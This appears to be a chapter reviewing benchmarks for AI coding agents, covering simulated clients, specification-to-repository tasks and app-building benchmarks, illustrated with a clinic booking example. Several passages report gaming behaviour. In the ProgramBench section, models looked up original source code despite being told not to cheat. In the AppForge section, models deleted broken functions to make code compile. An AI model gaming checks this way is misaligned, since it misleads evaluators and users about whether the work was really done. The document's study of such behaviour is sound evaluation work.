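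Evaluators could reduce the overlap between the hidden document and the grading material by building the document from half of that material and scoring the software on the other half. If clarified documents still raised the score, the conversation must have conveyed something about the software beyond the graded items. Evaluators could also give the coding agent the entire hidden document and compare its score with the score it gets from a clarified document. The difference would show how much a better conversation could help.

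GPT-5.6 Sol played the client and was also one of the six models under test, so it might interpret the client's answers unusually well. The results give no clear sign of this, since it had the lowest effective question rate and already led on alignment without any conversation. But if a related model wrote the hidden documents, similar assumptions about what a game or a booking site normally includes could help GPT-5.6 Sol guess their contents. Repeating the test with a simulator and document writer from other companies would be a simple check. In the code experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both the clarified documents and the software, so using a different coding agent would show whether the documents are useful to any model other than their author.

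### How well simulated users stand in for people

The most detailed comparisons with people come from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, which tests how an agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people.

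Differences in the conversations may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in about 15%. Simulators also tended to supply details such as order numbers up front, and they complained less when something went wrong. A simulated clinic manager with these habits would answer a question about visits with a paragraph covering both lengths, while a real manager busy with a patient might just write "depends". Zhou, Sun and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to coding.

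An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point gap could reorder many leaderboards, so scores from clarification tests that use different simulators aren't comparable.

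They also recruited people in four countries. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first. The researchers defined the hardest tasks as the ones where all five simulated runs failed, so any success with a person would have counted as an underestimate by the simulator. The agent's 30.8% success rate with people on those tasks is therefore weaker evidence that the simulator underestimates the agent when tasks are hard.

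Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on maths problems or documents, then tested whether a simulator would lead to the same ratings of the assistants as people had given. With a plain simulator, the ratings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Giving the simulator a profile of each user, with details such as message length, how the person gave feedback and what they already knew, raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. In the tutoring task, a simulated conversation cost about 9 cents and a human one $5.33.

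However, Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same person's real conversation, so the simulator had information that evaluators wouldn't have about a new client. The correlations also compare averages over groups of conversations, and a simulator can get an average right while predicting any one person's behavior poorly. This may be good enough for choosing between two assistants, but it wouldn't show whether this particular manager would have mentioned the forty minutes.

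Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, grouped real and simulated conversations by how the user behaved, then measured how much the mix of groups differed, with zero meaning an identical mix. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest of 24 simulators differed from real users by 0.246. Simulators were better at imitating how people make requests and give background than their style. That is mildly reassuring for clarification tests, which depend more on what the client reveals than on tone.

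*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared simulated follow-up messages with the ones developers had sent. In 59.65% of 171 cases, the simulated message contained everything the developer had asked for, and in another 29.82% the two messages shared at least one requirement. The comparison excluded 39 cases in which the developer, the simulator or both had no substantive follow-up. A simulator should also add nothing when the developer would add nothing, so these figures may somewhat overstate how faithful it is.

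Newer benchmarks start from recorded sessions to keep simulators closer to real behaviour. *SWE-Together* (2026) bases the simulated user's corrections on what the original user said, and *UserSWE* (2026) draws its personas from real development sessions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) also tests the simulator by replaying a session with one agent that repeats the actions the user had objected to and another that avoids them. A faithful simulator should object less to the second agent, so one that just repeats the recorded complaints will fail. These methods all need a recording, but recordings of people using coding agents begin after somebody has decided to build something. They contain few conversations like the ones the developer had during the morning at the clinic's reception desk.

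For now, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people in place of the simulators to see whether the ranking holds. An overly helpful simulator may raise every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged, but it could also hide the advantage of a model that handles answers like "depends" well. That model would probably be the better choice for the clinic.

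## Building a repository from a written specification

Suppose the clinic's developer has finished the interviews and written everything down, including the forty-minute first visit. Some benchmarks start at this point. The agent gets an empty folder and a specification, and must deliver a complete project that somebody else can install and run. It has far more to decide than on SWE-bench because it has no existing code whose structure it can copy, and it still can't ask anyone questions.

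### How E2E-SWE builds a task

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's benchmark for building a repository from a written specification, which is one of the most carefully checked so far. It has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages, and a little over half are in Python. Each task comes from a GitHub project, such as a parser, a database tool or a networking library. The median project has 7,360 lines of code.

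A software engineer, working with a language model, writes the hidden tests first. Earlier benchmarks often reused the project's own tests, but those may call private helper functions, as the pylint tests did with `get_annotation`. The new tests use only the project's public interface and check only results a user could observe.

The engineer then writes the specification to match the tests. Every behaviour that a test checks must appear in the specification or follow from a standard convention, and every behaviour in the specification must have a test. If the clinic's booking program were one of the tasks, the comparison might look like this:

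| What the test checks | What the specification contains | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| A first visit at 9:00 ends at 9:40 | "First visits last forty minutes" | Nothing, because they match |
| A booking for 30 February fails | No mention of invalid dates | Nothing, because any calendar program should reject the date |
| Free slots appear in order of the doctor's surname | "Return all free slots" | Adds the order to the specification, or lets the test accept any order |
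| No test | "Patients can export their bookings" | Writes a test or deletes the sentence |

The median specification is about 17,000 characters long and has 38 tests. The specifications leave out the files, private functions and internal structure, so the model can choose its own.

The agent has four hours to work in a container, an isolated environment that already has the necessary libraries but no internet access. It must also write an installation script. To grade the project, the evaluators copy its code into a fresh container, run the script and run the hidden tests. A project that depends on a temporary file left over from development will therefore fail, as it would when the clinic tried to install it.

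### Checking that a perfect score is possible

E2E-SWE counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so one unfair test can make a task impossible. OpenAI's audits found many unfair tests in tasks that each covered a single change. A whole project has many more requirements, so there are more places where the tests might not match the specification.

Two model reviewers check each task with different information. One reads the tests and the original project but not the specification, and looks for important functions that have no test and tests that depend on internal details. The other reads the tests and the specification but not the project, so it can't use the code to fill gaps in the specification. Coding agents then attempt the task, and a third reviewer examines each failed test to decide whether the agent's program broke a stated requirement or the test rejected a program that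 met every requirement. Another model fixes any flaws in the task, and the process repeats for several rounds.

Ding and colleagues repeated the check of failed tests on the finished benchmark, using 744 attempts, one by each of four models at every task. Claude Opus 5, one of the four models, acted as judge. In 29 attempts (3.9%), it attributed at least one failed test to the task rather than to the model. Ignoring those failed tests would have changed 16 attempts (2.2%) from failed to solved. The other 13 also contained mistakes by the model.

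These figures are encouraging, but the 3.9% isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken, because it is a share of attempts and OpenAI counted tasks. Each task had four attempts, so the 29 attempts came from between 8 and 29 tasks, or 4% to 16% of the benchmark.

Ding and colleagues point out that the judge may also wrongly call a task flawed when the judge has missed a requirement elsewhere in a long specification. It followed the same procedure as the reviewers who had helped to repair the tasks, so both checks could miss a kind of flaw that models tend to overlook. With 38 tests for several thousand lines of code, some faulty projects probably pass, but the audit examined only failures, so it doesn't show how many.

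### Scores on E2E-SWE and NL2Repo-Bench

*NL2Repo-Bench*, an older benchmark with a similar form, shows how much matching tests to requirements may matter. Each of its 104 tasks is to build a Python library from an empty folder. Annotators wrote the specifications by working backwards from finished projects, and those projects' original tests grade the results. To make the tests usable, the specifications give the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that the tests call. The specifications average about 18,800 tokens.

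*NL2Repo-Bench* (December 2025) reported that the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 40.2% of the tests on average. No agent passed every test in more than five projects. Average scores have since risen to 75.3 for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026).

However, complete projects are still rare on that benchmark. Ding and colleagues ran the same 13 models on both benchmarks and counted only the tasks on which every test passed. Here are the results for six of the models.

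| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

Every model did worse on NL2Repo-Bench, although its projects are mostly smaller. Ding and colleagues suspect that missing requirements and overly strict tests make many of its tasks impossible, which would explain why such different models got similar scores. But they didn't audit the failures on NL2Repo-Bench, and they have an interest in showing that their own benchmark is better. NL2Repo-Bench also had a review, in which a senior engineer examined failed tests and corrected the documents. The low scores are a good reason to audit the failures, but they don't show by themselves that many of the tasks are impossible.

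Remembering the original projects, which are public, could also have raised the models' scores. Ding and colleagues calculated the share of 12-token sequences in a model's code that also occur in the original. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, this share exceeded half on 24 to 30 tasks, depending on the model. Their solve rates on those tasks ranged from 0.6 percentage points lower to 9.6 points higher than on the other tasks.

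That comparison can't show how the three models would have done without the memorised code, since the projects they remembered may have been harder or easier than average. GPT-5.6 Sol's results are better evidence that copying isn't necessary. It solved 61.2% of the tasks, and its overlap didn't exceed 14.35% on any of them. It could still have remembered how a project was organised without remembering the code itself.

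### Requirements that agents overlook

Agents given a complete specification still leave parts of it out. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, using E2EDevBench, a set of 50 Python projects. (E2EDev is a different benchmark.) A language model drafted each requirements document from the project's code and README, and people corrected the draft.

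The agent's project may have a different structure from the original, so the original tests might not run on it. A second agent adapts the tests to the new project but may not change the project itself. A model judge then reads the code and the test results and checks three times whether each requirement is implemented. A requirement counts as implemented only if the judge marks it that way all three times. On 546 requirements, the judge agreed with three graduate students 76% to 84% of the time, while the students agreed with one another 78% to 88% of the time.

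The best arrangement, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro (now an old model) as a developer and then as a tester, met 53.5% of the requirements. Adding a designer before the developer lowered the result to 32.8%. Zeng and colleagues think the developer followed the designer's plan even where it departed from the requirements. In the clinic example, this would mean the developer gave every patient fifteen minutes because the design did, even though the specification gave new patients forty.

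The researchers also looked for the causes of 1,000 unmet requirements. A language model suggested a cause for each one, and people corrected the suggestions.

| Cause | Share of unmet requirements |
|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the requirement | 27.9% |
| It misunderstood or oversimplified the requirement | 22.2% |
| Another feature that this one depended on had failed | 21.0% |
| It handled only the simplest case | 12.5% |
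| Its own tests were too weak to reveal the fault | 5.7% |
| An early design decision made the requirement impossible to meet | 5.6% |
| It lacked the technical ability | 3.2% |
| It lost track of information or planned work | 1.9% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that planning and comprehension hold agents back more than coding does. The table supports this, but the evidence is more mixed when they sort the unmet requirements by what was wrong with the code. In 34.1% of cases the agent had built the whole feature but it gave wrong results, slightly more than the 32.4% in which the feature was missing. It can also be hard to tell from a finished program whether the agent misunderstood a requirement or coded it badly.

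The agents' own tests did little to reveal these problems. On average, 93.1% of the tests that agents wrote for their own projects passed, compared with 59.7% of the adapted tests. An agent that relies on its own tests may therefore stop with much of the work undone.

A model can also stop early without misjudging its progress. In *NL2Repo-Bench*, GPT-5 left 84.5% of the tasks without declaring them finished, often because it had paused to wait for the user. For example, it might set up the folders and ask whether to proceed. The benchmark had no user to reply, so the work ended there, though a real user such as the clinic's manager might have welcomed the question.

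*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an outside check on its progress. Its 20 problems come from an online judge for university programming courses, a site that runs students' code and reports the result. An agent may submit its project between 2 and 18 times, depending on the problem, and learns each time whether the code gave a wrong answer, ran too slowly or failed in some other way. This is a little like showing successive versions to a client, except that the judge has a complete and exact set of tests.

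Most of the problems supply some code. Only those in the hard group start with none, and the reported averages imply that there are five of them. Tests count for 80% of the final score and a code review for 20%. The review looks for violations such as the use of a forbidden library. The best combination, GPT-5 in the Codex harness, scored 76.73 on the tests and 82.31 on the review, which gives a final score of 77.85. But a project can get most of the credit and still fail, and the overall acceptance rate in the study was only 27.38%.

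### An existing program as the specification

Specifying a large program in writing takes a long time, and it is easy to leave something out. ProgramBench and MirrorCode avoid much of this work by giving the agent a finished program to run, without its source code. If the clinic wanted to replace an old booking program, an agent could book a first visit in it, see that the program allots forty minutes, and write new code that does the same.

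*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks built from open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. The agent receives a program and its documentation and writes its own version, choosing the programming language and structure. To create the hidden tests, another agent ran the original program with many inputs and recorded the outputs. The median task has 770 tests.

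The agent could have discovered any behaviour in these tests by running the same command. Yang and colleagues also checked that no test used an option missing from the documentation. But a large program accepts an enormous number of inputs, so the agent has to choose which to try. Ding and colleagues point out that finding out what the program does can be harder than writing the code.

Yang and colleagues compare running the old program to asking a product manager what should happen in a particular case. The comparison partly holds, since the agent has to choose good questions. However, the program always gives a definite result, while the clinic's manager may answer "the usual" or remember the wrong rule. The manager can also explain which rules matter and which were a mistake. Without that explanation, a perfect copy of the old program would keep its mistakes.

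In May 2026, none of nine models passed all the tests on any ProgramBench task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a panel of model judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks for cheating, mostly by looking up the original code. The judges often disagreed, which is a good argument for blocking the internet instead of trying to detect cheating afterwards.

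Newer models pass many more of the tests. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on 30 randomly chosen tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol passed an average of 79.5% of the tests alone. When it could delegate work to subagents, which work in parallel, it passed 84.2% but cost about 2.6 times as much.

The study also shows how much a score can depend on when the agent stops. In all 17 GPT-5.6 Sol runs that the researchers read, across seven hard tasks, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. While rebuilding skeema, a database tool, it never ran a check that connected to a database.

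The agent did better on some tasks when an extra instruction told it to try out the original program's whole public interface before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour at the end. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on atlas, another database tool, rose from 47% to 75%. Across the hard tasks, the average gain was 6.7 points but the median was only 1.3, so a few tasks account for much of the benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% on atlas without the instruction. The older model's low scores were therefore partly due to its working habits, and a newer model has improved on them.

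Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, uses 25 programs and allows much more work on each. Each attempt on the current leaderboard can use up to seven days and 10 billion tokens. The agent's program must produce exactly the same output as the original program. The agent can see some of the tests, but about 34% stay hidden so that it can't pass by storing a table of expected answers. Epoch AI runs the finished code in a separate environment without the original, so the code can't call it.

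Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The original code is public, so memorisation may have helped. But the AI systems also rebuilt several programs with no sign of having memorised them, and failed on some they showed signs of having memorised, which suggests that memorisation wasn't the main reason for their success.

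### When one failed test decides the result

The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI describes gotree as solved, although these versions failed under MirrorCode's own rule, which requires every test to pass.

All-or-nothing scoring becomes much harsher as the number of tests grows. If each test has the same chance p of passing, and the results are independent, then the chance that all n tests pass is

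P(all pass) = pⁿ

For 38 tests and a 99% chance on each, this is 0.99³⁸, or about 68%.

| Number of tests | 95% chance per test | 99% chance per test | 99.9% chance per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (a short E2E-SWE suite) | 34% | 81% | 98% |
| 38 (the E2E-SWE median) | 14% | 68% | 96% |
| 96 (a long E2E-SWE suite) | 0.7% | 38% | 91% |
| 770 (the ProgramBench median) | Almost 0% | 0.04% | 46% |

An agent that gets each behaviour right 99 times in 100 would solve about two thirds of typical E2E-SWE tasks and almost no typical ProgramBench tasks. The near-zero results on ProgramBench could therefore come from programs that mostly work.

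Real failures are not independent, because one mistake often breaks many tests. The average pass rate alone can't show how many attempts passed every test. For example, if 100 attempts at the clinic's booking program each face 38 tests and the overall pass rate is 99%, then 38 of the 3,800 tests fail. There would be 99 perfect attempts if all the failures came from one attempt, perhaps because the program wouldn't start, but only 62 if they were spread across 38 attempts.

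Results on NL2Repo-Bench suggest that test failures are heavily clustered. Claude Opus 5 passed about 75% of the tests on average in one evaluation and every test on 22.1% of the projects in another. If each test independently had a 75% chance of passing, even a project with only 20 tests would pass completely just 0.3% of the time or so. The two evaluations used different setups, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some projects must be much easier than others, or failures must come in groups, and probably both are true.

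The same arithmetic applies to mistakes by the benchmark's builders. If 1% of all tests were unfair, and these were spread at random, about a third of tasks with 38 tests would be impossible. E2E-SWE therefore needs thorough checks of its tests. A partial score would hardly change with the same share of unfair tests.

Ding and colleagues defend their strict rule by arguing that one missing function can make a whole program useless. They add that a partial score depends on how the test writer happened to divide behaviour into tests. A search box with ten tests, for example, would count ten times as much as a cancellation deadline with one. *ProgramBench Vetted*, the company Vetto's 50-task benchmark on the same premise as ProgramBench, tries to reduce this problem by removing tests that repeat one another. It also aims not to give most of the credit to programs that reproduce only a shallow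 interface.

Neither rule accounts for how much a requirement matters to the client. Suppose the clinic's program passes 37 of 38 tests. If the failed test covers the forty-minute first visit, a partial score of 97% is far too high, because the program would disrupt the schedule whenever a new patient came. If the failed test covers the date format in an export that nobody uses, a score of zero is too low. The weights and blockers in ExpertCrowd-SWE handle this better, but someone who understands the project has to set them.

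Without such weights, the strict rule seems reasonable for a few dozen well-matched tests but hides too much when there are hundreds or thousands. Lyu and colleagues reported the share of tests passed on ProgramBench because the official rates were zero for nearly every run on the hard tasks, but Yang and colleagues warn that this share does not reliably measure how much of a program works.

### What somebody has already worked out

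The E2E-SWE results are good evidence that leading models can turn a clear specification into an installable project of several thousand lines without help. Ding and colleagues describe this as the second part of a process in which a person and a model first turn the goals into a specification and an agent then builds the project. A typical E2E-SWE specification is about 300 times as long as the clinic manager's 55-character request, mostly because it includes decisions that the agent would otherwise have to make.

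The specifications are also cleaner than most clients could provide. The people writing them could check them against a working program and a set of tests, and several rounds of review removed contradictions and gaps. A developer at the clinic might receive a document that contradicts itself about who can see free slots. A good developer would notice and ask. E2E-SWE gives no credit for this because it tries to remove every such problem before the agent starts. Evaluators could test the skill by putting a few contradictions back and recording whether the agent reports them or follows one version without mentioning the conflict.

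Agents make design decisions on these benchmarks, but the hidden tests don't grade them directly. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 60% had no more than three code files. In a long run by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all 7,728 lines of one program in a single file. Short code can be a virtue, and a single file may work well, but the tests don't measure how easily another developer could change the code later.

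*PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026) offers a way to measure one part of design by giving models the same 58 repositories twice, first with only the requirements and then with a complete code skeleton as well. If a model does much better with the skeleton, it probably had trouble choosing the structure or the names. The comparison would show only whether the model's structure led to working code, since a clumsy design can also produce working code.

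The choice of software also limits the results. These benchmarks mostly use libraries and command-line programs, whose output a computer can compare exactly. ProgramBench does not measure speed or memory use, so a copy could take a minute to do what the original did in a second and still pass. The clinic's patients would use the booking program through web pages, on phones and computers. The program could store every appointment correctly even if patients couldn't find the button to cancel one.

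## Building applications judged by using them

Patients judge the clinic's booking site by whether the page shows the free slots and the button makes a booking, because they never see the code. Some benchmarks grade an application the same way, by starting it, carrying out a user's actions and checking what appears on the screen. The application can have almost any internal design, as long as it does what the user expects.

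### A scenario and its code

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives 244 requirements from 46 small web projects on GitHub, such as calculators and games. It tests them with 703 scenarios, about three for each requirement. The scenarios follow behaviour-driven development, which describes each behaviour as a starting situation (given), a user's action (when) and an expected result (then). Language models drafted the material, and people revised about a fifth of the requirements and half of the test cases.

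One project is a piano that people play by clicking its keys. In this scenario, a short piece of Python code carries out each step.

| Step of the scenario | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Given that the page has loaded and shows the piano | Opens the page in Chrome and waits for the "a" key to appear |
| When the user clicks the "a" key | Finds the element labelled `piano-key-a` and clicks it |
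| Then the piano plays the note | Nothing |
| And the key lights up | Checks that the key has the style `active` |
| And the light goes out after 150 milliseconds | Waits 150 milliseconds and checks that the style has gone |

The code for the note is just `pass`, a Python instruction that does nothing and never fails, so a silent piano would pass this scenario.

The code also needs labels such as `piano-key-a`, which the prompt specifies. The published piano prompt calls the label `data-test-id` in its overview but `data-testid` in its requirements, and the test looks only for `data-testid`. A model that followed the overview would fail even if every key worked, much as a correct pylint fix would fail without `get_annotation`.

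A requirement counts as met only if all its scenarios pass. The best combination, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the simple framework GPT-Engineer, met 53.75% of the requirements and passed 69.41% of the scenarios. People with testing experience also judged a sample of the projects by hand. They agreed with the automatic checks at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 and with each other at 0.86, so faults like the silent piano probably don't distort most of the results.

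### One model or a team

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a team of agents builds better software than a single model. MetaGPT gives its agents roles such as product manager, architect and engineer, and they pass documents from one role to the next. In ChatDev, the agents work through design, coding and testing by talking to each other. These are the results with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Arrangement | Requirements met | Cost per project |
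|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 48.69% | $0.015 |
| GPT-Engineer: one model does everything | 53.75% | $0.016 |
| Self-Collaboration: analyst, coder and tester | 49.01% | $0.014 |
| MapCoder: four agents recall examples, plan, code and debug | 49.61% | $0.099 |
| ChatDev | 44.73% | $0.174 |
| MetaGPT | 5.39% | $0.090 |

Requirements got lost between agents. ChatDev's coding agent received general guidance but not the detailed requirements. MetaGPT's product manager kept rewriting and condensing the requirements, although its instructions were to restate them. Such a summary could easily omit the clinic's forty-minute first visit, and nothing passed to the later agents would show that it was missing.

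MetaGPT's score is still weak evidence against teams in general. Missing files, syntax errors and similar faults accounted for 44% of its failures, and with GPT-4o it passed only about half of the HumanEval problems, so this version had trouble even producing working code. With one of the Qwen models, ChatDev did better than every other arrangement. In the later study by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol also did better on ProgramBench when it could delegate, though at a much higher cost. A team probably helps only if every agent that needs the original requirements can read them.

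All of these models are old. On Vibe Code Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.39% and Claude Haiku 5.5 later scored 90.44%, so current models would probably meet far more of E2EDev's requirements.

### Vibe Code Bench

Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and letting a model write all the code. Vibe Code Bench tests it with 100 specifications, each less than a page long. The applications range from habit trackers to tools for approving a company's purchases.

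Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, explains why Vals AI, which runs the benchmark, gave up on unit tests. The company couldn't write them without knowing how each application would be organised, and a prompt that specified this would no longer resemble an ordinary user's request. Vals AI instead uses a browser agent, a model that operates the finished application as a user would.

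The agent follows 964 workflows with 10,131 substeps in total. GPT-5 drafted the specifications and workflows, and product managers revised them. A workflow for the clinic could have the agent register as a new patient, choose Tuesday at 9:00, confirm the booking and check that the appointment ends at 9:40.

The model that builds the application has up to five hours and can use a database, a mail server and a payment service in test mode. Its instructions prescribe the main web frameworks, which somewhat limits its design choices. The browser agent then opens a new session for each workflow and marks every substep as passed or failed. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps do. The application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and the benchmark score is the average over the 50 applications in the test set.

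In early 2026, Tran and colleagues reported that the best of 16 models scored 61.8%. By 11 November, many models on their leaderboard scored above 85%.

| Model, in the OpenHands harness | Score | Cost to build one application |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.77% | $22.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.39% | $19.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.91% | $8.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.59% | $38.51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 87.73% | $0.58 |
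| GPT-5.3-Codex, the leader in early 2026 | 61.77% | $11.91 |

The leading models' scores in early 2026 had standard errors of four to five points. Even if the errors are now half as large, the order of the top few models means little. The harness can affect the score more than the choice among those models. GPT-5.5 scored 69.85% in OpenHands and 58.19% in Codex, where each application also took much less time and money.

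In the original results, when an application started but failed a workflow, the most common cause was a missing feature (46.7% of failures), followed by problems with registration, login or user roles (20.4%). GPT-5.3-Codex also did worse on applications that needed payments and email, scoring 29.58% on the seven that needed both and 71.25% on those that needed neither.

### ViBench and Replit

ViBench comes from Replit, which sells an AI tool for building applications, and the investment firm Georgian. *Vibe Check*, by Vaezipoor, one of the benchmark's developers, describes how the team wrote plain-English product descriptions inspired by anonymised applications that Replit users had already built. One is a booking system for a barber shop, much like the clinic's. The descriptions allow any technology to be used. People wrote the test plans, which an automated evaluator follows. For an application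 that runs the party game Mafia, the evaluator plays a round to see whether the rules work.

The first version of *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) had 15 applications. Models either built an application from scratch or added a feature to an existing one. *ViBench* reported pass@1, counting an application only if it was fully correct. Claude Opus 4.6 led nine models with 46%, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 42%. These scores match 48 and 44 successes in 105 attempts, a difference too small to show which model is better.

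Scores from Vibe Code Bench and ViBench aren't comparable, even when counting only perfect applications. GPT-5.2 built 6 perfect applications out of 50 on Vibe Code Bench. ViBench's score also covers adding features to existing applications, which was easier than building whole applications when the model started from sound code. ViBench's test plans may also be less demanding.

Vaezipoor reports newer results from May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 86.5% on building 24 applications from scratch. Models had clearly improved, but probably by less than the rise from 46% suggests. A single attempt at 24 applications can't produce a score of 87.8% if each one is graded only as pass or fail, so the newer figure may include partial credit. It also leaves out the added features.

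Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to check changes to its own product, so it has good reason to want an accurate grader, since a bad one would lead it to release bad changes. But Georgian led a $400 million investment in Replit in March 2026, and the company benefits if customers believe that a short description is enough to get a working application, whereas ViBench starts from one that somebody has already written properly. After so many runs, Replit's product could also become tuned to the benchmark's applications. This conflict of interest gives Replit no obvious reason to favour Claude over GPT, but outside researchers should repeat the check of the grader.

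Across the original 16 models in Vibe Code Bench, Tran and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's score and how often it used a browser while building, mostly to test its own work. This may only reflect that better models do more of everything. In *Partial Routing* (2026), which used *ViBench* to compare ways of dividing work between models, the arrangement with the highest score in one run, 88.1, had its lead model open a browser in only 1 of 15 builds. It still spent about half of its steps on checks of some kind, so a browser may be just one of several ways to find mistakes.

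### Android applications

*AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to phones, with 101 problems based on open-source Android applications. The prompt describes the features, lists the test cases in plain language and gives the identifiers of buttons and other interface elements. Unusually, the model can read what the tests will check.

The grader compiles the code and runs the tests on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. It then uses a fuzzer, which feeds the application unexpected inputs to see whether it crashes. The clinic's patients would produce similar inputs by tapping "Book" twice or turning the phone halfway through a booking.

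Among 12 models, GPT-5 did best, with 18.8% of its applications functionally correct. Across all the models, about half of the correct applications still crashed at least once. Some models got around compiler errors by deleting the faulty functions instead of repairing them. When given a chance to fix code that wouldn't compile, GPT-4.1 did this in 91% of tasks and Kimi K2 in 65%. Such an application may compile and open normally, but anyone who tries to use the missing function will notice that it's gone.

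These models are also old, so the 18.8% is weak evidence of how current ones perform. According to Android Developers, Google's newer Android Bench 2.0 has 30 tasks that would take experienced developers days or weeks, some of which involve building an application from scratch. It uses a private codebase to reduce contamination.

### How reliable a browser agent is

Unlike a scripted check, which does the same thing every time, a browser agent has to find the right button and decide whether the result is good enough. Tran and colleagues compared browser agents with human testers on 18 applications with 1,401 substeps. Two of three testers checked each application by hand, without knowing which model had built it. Four models then carried out the same steps as browser agents.

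| Grader | Agreement with people on substeps |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.1% |
| Another person | 88.6% to 93.6% |

GPT-5.2 agreed with people less than half the time, which is worse than chance. It cost about 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have stopped early and marked the remaining steps as failed. GPT-5.2 was one of the best models at building the applications, so skill at building is a poor guide to skill at grading. Choosing it as the grader to save money would have produced very different scores.

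Vals AI uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose 86.4% looks close to the agreement between people. But some agreement happens by chance, especially if most steps pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the people and the agent each passed 80% of the steps, pₑ would be 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, and κ would be (0.864 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.575, which is only moderate agreement. If they each passed about half the steps, κ would be about 0.73. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many steps passed.

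The agent was right in some of the disagreements. Krishnan found that it sometimes kept looking until it found a working feature that a human tester had missed. But a very persistent grader can hide the fact that a feature is hard to find, and a patient who couldn't find the "Cancel" button would probably give up and phone the reception desk.

Browser agents also have trouble with some ordinary parts of a page. In February 2026, Vals AI gave its grading agent new tools for elements such as date pickers and made it better at waiting for a page to respond. A booking site depends on its date picker, so the earlier version might have failed a site that worked well for patients.

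The 90% rule makes such errors less harmful. Suppose a feature works, its workflow has ten substeps, and the agent wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the workflow has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing every substep. The 90% rule allows one failure, which raises the chance of passing to about 91%. All-or-nothing scoring suits exact tests of a program's output, but it would be much too harsh with a grader that makes these errors.

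But the allowance also lets real faults through. If the site wrongly gives a new patient fifteen minutes but the rest of the ten-step workflow works, the workflow still passes. This matters more now that scores are high. A grader that often failed working features couldn't have given Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 93.77%, so for top models it's more important to know how often the grader passes broken ones. The agreement study doesn't show this, because it used applications from much weaker models and didn't separate false passes from false failures.

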